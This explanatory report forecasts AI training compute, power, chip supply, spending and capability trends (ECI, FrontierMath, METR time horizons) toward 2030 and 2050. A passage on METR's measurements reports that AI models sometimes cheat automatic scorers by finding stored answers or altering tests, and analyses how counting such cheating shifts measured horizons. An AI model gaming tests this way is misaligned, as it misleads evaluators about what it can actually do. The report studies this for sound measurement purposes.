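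On investment, the researchers point out that the revenue of the leading AI companies had been growing about threefold a year. If that continued, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify clusters of this size. They also note that companies were already building larger clusters, and that the spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers were consistent with the trend until at least 2028. Beyond that, the argument is partly circular, because investment in compute depends on AI becoming more useful, and the researchers expect that investment to make AI more useful. They call investment the largest uncertainty in the forecast and say disappointing progress could lead companies to spend less on training.

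In 2024 Epoch thought that training runs might become three times as long by 2030. *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, instead suggests that they may have levelled off at around two months, because a company that trains for a year risks losing to a rival that starts later with better methods and chips. A shorter run needs more power to do the same amount of computation. With the efficient chips and 8-bit numbers in the table above, 10²⁹ FLOP takes about 2 GW over 300 days but about 10 GW over 60 days. The report's own estimate for the largest runs of 2030 is also about 10 GW.

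EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, worked with Epoch on a more detailed power forecast, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). The calculation divides the growth of compute by the improvements that save power:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

According to Epoch AI's summary, the researchers expected compute to grow four- to fivefold a year and run length to grow by 10–20% a year. The efficiency of leading AI chips had been improving by 40% a year. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and run length, using the middle of each range, gives 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold growth in power each year. The power of training clusters had grown more slowly in the past, at 2.2-fold a year. The final forecast used annual growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold and put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW, up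 from the 100 to 150 MW that S&P Global reported for 2025.

This is a forecast of demand. The researchers did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, and they warned that the upper end might not be feasible. They thought total AI capacity in the United States could plausibly exceed 50 GW by 2030. The 2024 study had expected utilities' plans to leave about 30 GW for AI.

In its main case of April 2025, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres of every kind will use about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, just under 3% of the world's total and more than twice as much as in 2024. A 60-day training run at 10 GW would use about 14 TWh, or 1.5% of the projected data-centre use. The world can easily generate this much energy, but delivering 10 GW to one site, or to a few sites with fast connections between them, is difficult because few power stations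 produce that much.

Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence* (2026) describes EPRI's newer estimate that data centres will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%. This national average hides differences between states. EPRI thinks the share could exceed 20% in several, including Oregon, Iowa and Nevada.

### What had happened by late 2026

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. It belongs to SpaceX, which now includes xAI. In June, Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July. A training run using all of that capacity for 100 days, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 15 times Grok 4's total, but a thirteenth of the 10²⁹ FLOP forecast for 2030. The site has several users, including Anthropic, so a single run would get less.

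The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the nine-month doubling that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for leading clusters. If the seven-month doubling continued, a single site could perform 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days by about September 2028.

Construction plans suggest a slower pace. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site on Epoch's June list for January 2028, would have 3.7 million H100 equivalents, which implies a doubling time of about ten months. At that rate, the date for 10²⁹ moves to about September 2029, and 2 × 10²⁹ becomes possible in mid-2030. But the list may understate what will exist in 2028, because companies now build the largest data centres in under two years and some may not have been visible in June 2026.

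Chip supply has grown about as fast as Epoch AI projected in its 2024 study. Epoch assumed that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of new chips by 44% a year. Together, these rates imply that the total computing power of each year's new chips would be 1.9 to 2.9 times that of the year before. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the computing power added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown while Nvidia was between two generations of chips, but they were not statistically significant.

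Energy efficiency has improved too. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with 1.7 for an actual H100, which is roughly the improvement the 2024 study projected.

The same article, which Epoch's Josh You wrote in May 2026, estimates that the world's capital spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. The biggest cloud companies had been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and this spending was absorbing most of their operating profits. In June, Epoch calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They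 would then have to fund any further growth in spending from borrowing, new investors or existing reserves.

OpenAI's plans suggest how much computing power one developer may need. You reports that the company expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 and to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In 2025 it reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, or very roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, 12 GW would cost about $155 billion a year. If OpenAI held its capacity at 12 GW from the end of 2027 through 2030, it would pay about $460 billion over those three years. Falling chip prices could reduce that total, and a continuing shortage could raise it.

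### Which limit is tightest

Chip supply seems to be the tightest limit on computing power at the end of 2026, although Epoch's 2024 study had expected power to become the main limit first. A guide to AI chips in Epoch AI's *Publications*, updated in November, says demand still exceeds supply. You reports that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026. A shortage of either chips or powered buildings could raise rental prices, since a customer needs both. But CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said its installation time had fallen from about three months to a matter of weeks during 2025. If electricity were the main shortage, new chips would probably wait longer before they could be switched on. This evidence comes from only one company.

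EPRI puts more weight on electricity. According to S&P Global, EPRI warned that individual training runs may come to need about as much power as major power plants produce, which would require new approaches to grid planning and permits. Epoch's researchers have become less worried about power. *AI in 2030* judged it unlikely to hold back training before 2028, because companies can build solar farms with batteries, generate power from gas without a grid connection, and divide a run among several sites. Both views may be right, since the country could have enough electricity for AI while any one place has too little.

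Training also competes with inference, the use of finished models to answer requests. *AI in 2030* argues that the two should grow together, since a better model does more valuable work for each operation. In May 2026, researchers at Epoch AI estimated on its *AI scaling* page that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which would tempt companies to move chips away from training. But in November they reported on the same page that capacity for agentic work, long tasks that a model carries out with software tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw speed of all chips had grown only 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster connections between chips can ease the shortage without a matching rise in FLOP.

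From 2028 to 2030, money may matter more than chips or power. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow for a while by taking a larger share. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as total chip supply. For that supply to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which You considers possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

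His colleague Campbell Hutcheson, however, argued in August that Anthropic's expansion makes financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. The two views are compatible, since Hutcheson was writing about the next purchases and You was writing about the end of the decade.

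The 2030 forecast could still come true even if spending stopped growing after 2026. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them during that year. If they sell 2.5 times as many in 2026, spending then stays flat, and a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the total would reach about 225 million by the end of 2029. A 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 29 million, or 13% of them. *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run used about 2.5% in 2025, so one developer would have to devote a far larger share of the world's chips to a single model than anyone did that year.

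If sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would be about 870 million, and the same run would need only about 3% of that total. But spending would have to nearly double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to about $7 trillion in 2029.

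## Extending measured capability trends

To estimate what AI systems trained with all this computing power could do in 2030, forecasters collect test results, fit a curve to them and extend it. They mainly use three measures: the score on a single benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of the tasks a system can complete. The arithmetic is simple in each case, and forecasters disagree mostly about which results to include and what shape of curve to fit.

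### The S-shaped curve of a single benchmark

Scores on a benchmark stay near zero while the tasks are too hard for every model, then climb, then level off as they approach 100%. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date when the score reaches 50%, and k sets the curve's steepness. Forecasters often work with the odds, meaning the share of tasks a model solves divided by the share it fails. If the score follows a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every year, so a forecaster can extend a straight line and convert the result back into a percentage.

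On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81. The two are nearly equal because each roughly doubles the odds. In the middle of the curve, a step of 0.71 takes a model from 50% to 67%. Someone who watches only percentage points sees a gain of 2 points near the bottom of the curve and 17 in the middle, and may think AI has suddenly sped up when the underlying rate has not changed.

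Epoch AI used this method in *AI in 2030*. The researchers collected scores from leaderboards and model releases and kept only those from models that were plausibly the best at release. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0%. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. They then fitted a logistic curve to the scores as a function of date alone, without any data on compute or training methods, and drew a 90% prediction band around it. They warn that their overall uncertainty is wider than the band.

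A forecaster can use this method only once scores have begun to rise. While every model scores close to zero, many different curves fit the data, so the data can't be used to predict when the rise will begin. In 2025, Epoch gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without human help, a task on which larger models had not yet made much visible progress. Its researchers knew that faulty tasks can make a score of 100% impossible, but expected this to matter little because most of their data points were well below any such ceiling.

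### Mathematics and software: the forecasts and the results

FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of original mathematics problems, some as hard as professional research, with answers that a computer can check. When it appeared in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that solving the hardest ones without a specialist would take something like a graduate student working with AI and algebra software. Epoch later added an even harder set, called tier 4.

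*AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projected that AI could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. That happened sooner for tier 4, the hardest tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) gives Anthropic's Fable 5 88% on tier 4 and 87% on the easier tiers. At the start of the year, the company's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) claimed that the model of that name scored 98% on tier 4, which is all but one of its current 43 problems.

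The two Anthropic models may not have faced the same questions. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that answers correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the errors held down earlier scores. But even if 42% of the tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model scoring 10% on the old set would have scored only about 17% on a sound one, so most of the remaining gain to 88% must have come from better models.

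The software forecasts are harder to judge. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was around 70% when Epoch wrote its report, and Epoch expected AI to solve the benchmark in 2026. By February the top score was 80.9%, close to the ceiling of about 84% that the faulty tasks imposed. The forecast was roughly right if "solved" means reaching that ceiling, but wrong if it means nearing 100%.

For RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people about eight hours each, the extrapolated date was 2027. That date depends on a guess about the highest achievable score, which nobody knows. The researchers counted a score of 1.5 as 100%, which was the low end of their estimate. A higher maximum would make the date later.

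Correctly predicting when AI will solve a benchmark doesn't show what people could do with that AI. Mathematicians told Epoch that an AI able to solve FrontierMath might check calculations, test conjectures and handle routine technical work. OpenAI now claims that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems, which would go well beyond those tasks. Epoch had thought it plausible that AI would prove substantial results on its own before 2030, but had no trend to calculate a date from. Epoch also found no software benchmark that properly covered large open-ended projects, such as building a new database from a general description of what it should do.

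### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The ECI stays useful longer than any single benchmark because it links benchmarks through the models scored on more than one of them. Suppose one laboratory tests models A and B on an easy benchmark, and another tests models B and C on a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare A with C even though they have no benchmark in common.

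Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into an equation. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers are among the authors. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score of m on b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark's slope is high if its tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

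In Epoch's data, for example, GPT-5 mini, at a medium setting, scored 78% on a set of school competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, so its capability must lie between the difficulty levels of the two. The smaller GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath. After taking their other results into account, Epoch gave mini an ECI of 142.0 and nano 138.8.

The equation contains no dates and no information about compute, so the method did not force the nearly straight line that appeared when the researchers plotted the best models' capabilities against their release dates. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore anchored its published index, which has no maximum, at two convenient points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

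A single number can hide differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index could also rise while some skill that employers need hardly improves. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

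### From 167 to 230

Epoch AI calculates that the top ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth sped up in April 2024, rising by 90% to about 15 points a year. April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning models, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

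GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. If the top score kept rising by 14 to 15 points a year, it would reach about 230 at the end of 2030. If growth slowed to its pace before April 2024, about 8 points a year, the top score would reach just over 200.

It is hard to say what an AI with an ECI score of 230 could do. Epoch publishes curves that convert an ECI score into an expected result on each benchmark, but these are useful only where models still score differently on the benchmark. A model at 230 would be expected to score close to 100% on almost all of today's benchmarks, and so would a considerably weaker model.

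The same problem already affects the strongest models. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, most of those benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Epoch's 90% range for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, ran from 151.5 to 158.4, or about half a year's progress. Ho and colleagues add that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far. The top of the scale can shift as more results arrive.

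On 4 November 2026, Epoch changed the method behind the index to a Bayesian model. It gives a range of plausible values for every capability and difficulty, whereas the earlier method looked for the single best value. Epoch says the new uncertainty estimates are better justified and that the method allows direct comparisons between models. Astra's score of 167 and the growth of 14 to 15 points a year both predate the change. Forecasters should therefore take the starting score and the growth rate from the same version of the index. Harder tests are still needed to establish what a score of 230 means.

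### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by the time people with the relevant skills need to do it. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time people doing them. When they have no timing for a task, they estimate it. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each.

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task:

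chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve.

If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of less than four minutes. For an employer who can't easily check the work, the relevant horizon is therefore much shorter than the one in most headlines.

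A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model may finish such a task in minutes, and it may still fail at a task that takes a person ten minutes. The timings come from people who are new to the code or the project, so an experienced team member might need much less time for similar work.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
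| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut delays a forecast by about a third of a doubling time.

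### Three doubling times and three futures

METR's January analysis gave three doubling times for the same measure, depending on which models it included. The last column below starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings to the end of 2030 | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 9.1 | About 3 working years |
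| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 13.7 | About 80 working years |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 20.1 | About 7,000 working years |

All three calculations use the same starting point and assume exponential growth, so the more than 2,000-fold gap comes entirely from the choice of when the present trend began. Using only the newer models captures any change that reasoning models brought, but leaves fewer results for estimating the pace of growth.

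Epoch's analysis gives some reason to prefer the middle of this range. It found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the doubling time was 196 days before that, it would now be 140 days, and the time horizon would reach about 40 working years by the end of 2030. Even that may be too fast, because the 196-day figure already includes recent models, so the pace before the change must have been slower. The AI Futures Project used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its first update of 2026, close to METR's 131 days.

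The ECI can serve as a rough cross-check. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. A rise from GPT-5's score of 150 to 230 would be 16 doublings, which would take the time horizon from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 117 working years. But the conversion comes from METR's results, so this estimate doesn't independently support the middle row. The estimate is also very sensitive to the conversion rate. At 4 points per doubling, it would be about 1,900 working years, and at 6 points about 18.

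Ho and colleagues made a similar conversion in 2025. They expected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But applying their published formula to the capability score they forecast for that date gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. They also put the doubling time at around five months in the main text and four in a footnote, a small difference whose effect grows quickly in an exponential forecast.

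Tasks this long would be almost impossible to test by METR's method. To time a three-year task before the end of 2030, someone would have to start it in 2027. For a task of 80 or 7,000 working years, METR would have to divide the work among many people, and the result would then depend on how well they worked together. The figures are best read as a sign that the measure will stop making sense before 2030 if growth continues at close to its recent pace.

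### Where METR's measurements run out

METR already has too few long tasks. Suppose a test contains 20 independent tasks, each about as long as a model's true horizon, so the model should solve half of them. By chance alone, its measured success rate would typically be off by 11 percentage points. With β again at 0.6, an error of that size changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Repeating the same 20 tasks would help only a little, because the model may find those particular tasks unusually easy or hard.

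In May 2026, METR warned that measured horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so it reported only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. In June it described its new figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Starting from 12 hours in February, the best horizon would have passed 16 hours by the end of April under all three doubling times. By the end of November it would have reached about 34, 58 or 122 hours, depending on the doubling time, and the existing tests cannot measure that difference.

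AI models can also sometimes cheat by satisfying an automatic scorer without doing the task, for instance by finding the stored answer or altering the test. When METR detects cheating, it usually counts the attempt as a failure. This keeps these attempts from raising the horizon, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly.

How researchers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon as much as several months of progress. Suppose that a model honestly solves 40% of 16-hour tasks, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. If the researchers count cheating as failure, the same curve gives a horizon of about 10 hours. Leaving out those attempts gives 16 hours, and counting them as successes gives 26. A forecaster who compares two models needs to know that the researchers treated cheating the same way for both and looked for it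 equally hard.

### Exponential, faster or flattening

The usual case for an exponential curve starts from training compute, which has grown by a roughly constant factor each year while the ECI has risen in a straight line. If a fixed number of ECI points keeps corresponding to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon will keep doubling at regular intervals. The argument also implies that the horizon would grow more slowly if compute did, which would end the trend.

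Forecasters who expect faster-than-exponential growth argue that later doublings should be easier. A person who can manage a one-month project usually needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task requires planning and recovering from mistakes. The AI Futures Project's modellers add that if AI ever becomes as good as people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up before then. AI could also shorten each doubling by helping with AI research, which Epoch names as one way progress could be faster than projected in *AI in 2030*.

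The first part of this argument is plausible for work with many similar steps. It is weaker for a long project whose goals change or whose early mistakes become apparent only years later. The argument from infinity also depends on AI reaching human level on tasks of every length, which is part of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

The speed-up in 2024 may have been a single shift to a faster pace rather than the start of continuing acceleration. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that reported on Epoch's study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, wrote that three of four measures showed non-linear growth and concluded that capabilities were rising faster and faster. But growth that speeds up once and then holds steady at the new pace is also non-linear, because no single straight line fits the whole period. The ECI looks more like this, since Epoch found that it had advanced linearly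 since September 2024.

Those who expect the trend to flatten can point to the same change in 2024. Developers initially used little compute for the extra training that produces reasoning models, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Epoch cites reports that this stage could soon use as much compute as the initial training. After that, compute for this stage can't keep growing faster than total compute for long, and progress may slow even if spending continues to rise.

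In 2025, Epoch found little support for claims that AI progress had already "hit a wall". GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4, scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. Across many models, a tenfold increase in compute had raised scores on that test by 14%. Epoch concluded that larger models were improving about as much as expected, but that the money, data and power needed for each further step were becoming harder to find.

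Past results can't show whether a trend will stay exponential, because a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. In logistic growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. If the time horizon eventually leveled off at one working year, or 2,000 hours, its growth at 12 hours would be only 0.6% slower than exponential, a difference too small for any test of AI to detect.

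A small change in successive doubling times has a similar effect. The next table starts again from 12 hours in February 2026 and a first doubling of 131 days, but each later doubling takes either 10% more or 10% less time than the one before.

| Each further doubling takes | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 72 hours | About 3 working years |
| The same time | 83 hours | About 80 working years |
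| 10% less time | 103 hours | Infinite from September 2029 |

After a year, the highest figure is only 1.4 times the lowest. That gap is smaller than the typical error from a test with 20 long tasks, so METR would need many more such tasks to tell the curves apart by early 2027. By 2030, the choice of curve would affect the forecast far more than any plausible error in the starting point.

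## Growth after 2030 as spending approaches a ceiling

Most of the recent growth in training compute has come from rising spending, which can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. A trend that holds until 2030 is therefore a poor guide to 2050. For a training run of a given length,

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Compute for the largest runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about six years. Once AI spending reaches the largest share of the economy that anyone will devote to it, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If spending then rises by 4% a year and price-performance by 45%, compute grows about 1.5-fold a year, and another 10,000-fold increase takes almost 23 years.

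Current estimates change that answer only a little. Epoch AI divided the rated performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The table combines these figures with spending that grows by 3% a year after inflation, roughly as fast as the world economy.

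| Price-performance growth | Compute growth per year | Time for a 10,000-fold increase | Increase from 2030 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend, with spending still rising fast | 4.5-fold | 6 years | 10 trillion-fold |
| 66% | 1.71-fold | 17 years | 46,000-fold |
| 49% | 1.53-fold | 21.5 years | 5,300-fold |
| 36% | 1.40-fold | 27 years | 850-fold |

If training compute grew at the 49% annual rate from 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP per run in 2030, a run in 2050 would use about 10³³ FLOP. Extending the recent trend instead gives 2 × 10⁴² FLOP, more than a billion times as much.

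Epoch's estimate covers only twelve quarters, and progress within them was uneven. Price-performance improved by 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives a similar rate, with Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, or 49% a year over nine years. But that compares only two chips, and manufacturers would have to keep up the pace for another quarter of a century.

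### When spending could stop rising

AI spending was almost 1% of world output in 2026. If it kept growing by 70% a year, the recent pace of the biggest cloud companies, while the economy grew by 3%, it would pass 10% in 2031 and equal world output around 2036. Nobody knows where between those points investors would stop, but a ceiling ten times as high would delay the slowdown by less than five years.

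Vladimir Nesov, in the online essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), expected the slowdown sooner. By his figures, the systems used for single training runs grew from about 24,000 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to 100,000 better chips in 2024, and developers planned to use 400,000 to 500,000 still better ones in 2026. Their raw computing power would rise about 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Cost was rising 2.35-fold a year, and at that rate a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 system borderline plausible but the 2030 one implausible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

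If spending stops rising in 2028, further growth has to come from price-performance alone, which he estimated improves 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have gained about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that gain would take 22 years, until 2050. With Epoch's newer figure of 49% a year, it would take until 2047, or 2046 if spending also grew with the economy.

One reader of the essay argued that growth would slow less, because chipmakers would keep building factories and have to cut their profit margins. He estimated that they would make 30% more chips each year, each 20% better, for annual growth of 1.56-fold. That brings the date forward to about 2045. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of a system's cost, so eliminating them would be a one-time gain of less than three years.

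His cut-off in 2028 now looks cautious. The industry's annual spending in 2026 already exceeds $770 billion, although it is spread across many companies and sites. Hardware costs may also rise more slowly than he assumed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the cost of leading systems had grown 1.9-fold a year. If costs grew at that rate from his 2026 figure, a leading system would cost about $330 billion in 2030.

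Nesov also expected a second 2,000-fold increase to achieve less than the first, because developers will have used up the available text. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If that share is one thirty-second, the best ratio may be 240 tokens per active parameter. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 1,400 trillion tokens instead of about 400 trillion. The public web holds roughly 500 trillion. A developer could repeat 100 trillion good tokens 14 times, but experiments suggest that repetition loses most of its value at around that point.

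### Longer lead times

Spending may slow down before it reaches any ceiling. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that investors will not commit to expanding compute a thousandfold at once, because it would cost at least a thousand times as much and nobody knows whether it would be profitable. They doubt the result of one economic model, GATE, which implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. They expect investors to expand about tenfold at a time and see what the resulting products earn before paying for the next stage.

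Each stage takes longer than the last, since larger projects need things that are slower to build.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
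| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, the period between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. In 2025, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster only to about 2032. Their date is later because the delays accumulate in their projection from one round of investment to the next.

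Edelman and Ho also give reasons why the slowdown might be smaller. Better benchmarks could help investors judge returns before a product is on sale. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments could pay for faster construction. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. Edelman and Ho think lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although the figure in their main argument is a full year. Their argument also concerns a company's total compute, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share.

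The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending that year, which exceeded the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. Meta's Hyperion data centre was due by January 2028, while they had expected it in late 2029 or 2030. Builders have become faster at constructing data centres. But new chip factories have the longest lead time in the table, and chips are already the scarcest input.

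### Limits on energy efficiency

Price-performance can't improve forever either, because every operation uses some electricity. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient chips could become using CMOS, the technology behind almost all current processors. These chips lose energy as heat when they switch transistors and charge the tiny wires between them.

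Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and a reliable transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times that minimum. The researchers estimated that an operation on 4-bit numbers requires between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. They also estimated ranges for the length, voltage and capacitance of the wires, then drew random values from all these ranges to find plausible totals for energy use.

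The central estimate of the efficiency limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The energy needed rises with the square of the number of bits, so this equals about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The estimate's typical error is a factor of five in either direction.

If the efficiency of leading chips keeps improving by 40% a year from the H100's level in 2023, it will reach the 207-fold limit around 2039. It would reach a limit five times lower around 2034 and one five times higher around 2044, still before 2050.

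Electricity then becomes the main cost of computing. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if chips became free, a 207-fold gain in efficiency would make a given amount of computation only about 2,300 times cheaper than in 2023, unless electricity prices also fell. Developers would already have used part of that reduction by 2030. With budgets growing by 3% a year, the rest would let compute grow less than 300-fold between 2030 and 2050, far short of both the 5,300-fold growth in the table above and Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase.

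The energy would be hard to supply. At the efficiency limit, a run of 10³³ FLOP with 16-bit numbers would use almost 1,000 TWh, about as much as the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. With 4-bit numbers it would use about 60 TWh, but nobody has shown that developers can train the largest models that way.

These limits apply only to conventional chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu left out optical connections, carbon nanotubes, chips that compute in memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. Any of these could become practical by 2050. A forecaster who expects 5,000-fold growth after 2030 is probably relying on at least one of them, or on much cheaper electricity.

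### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Better methods could keep AI improving after compute growth slows. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds in a year, researchers count that as threefold algorithmic progress. The measure usually includes gains from better training data as well as from algorithms.

The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

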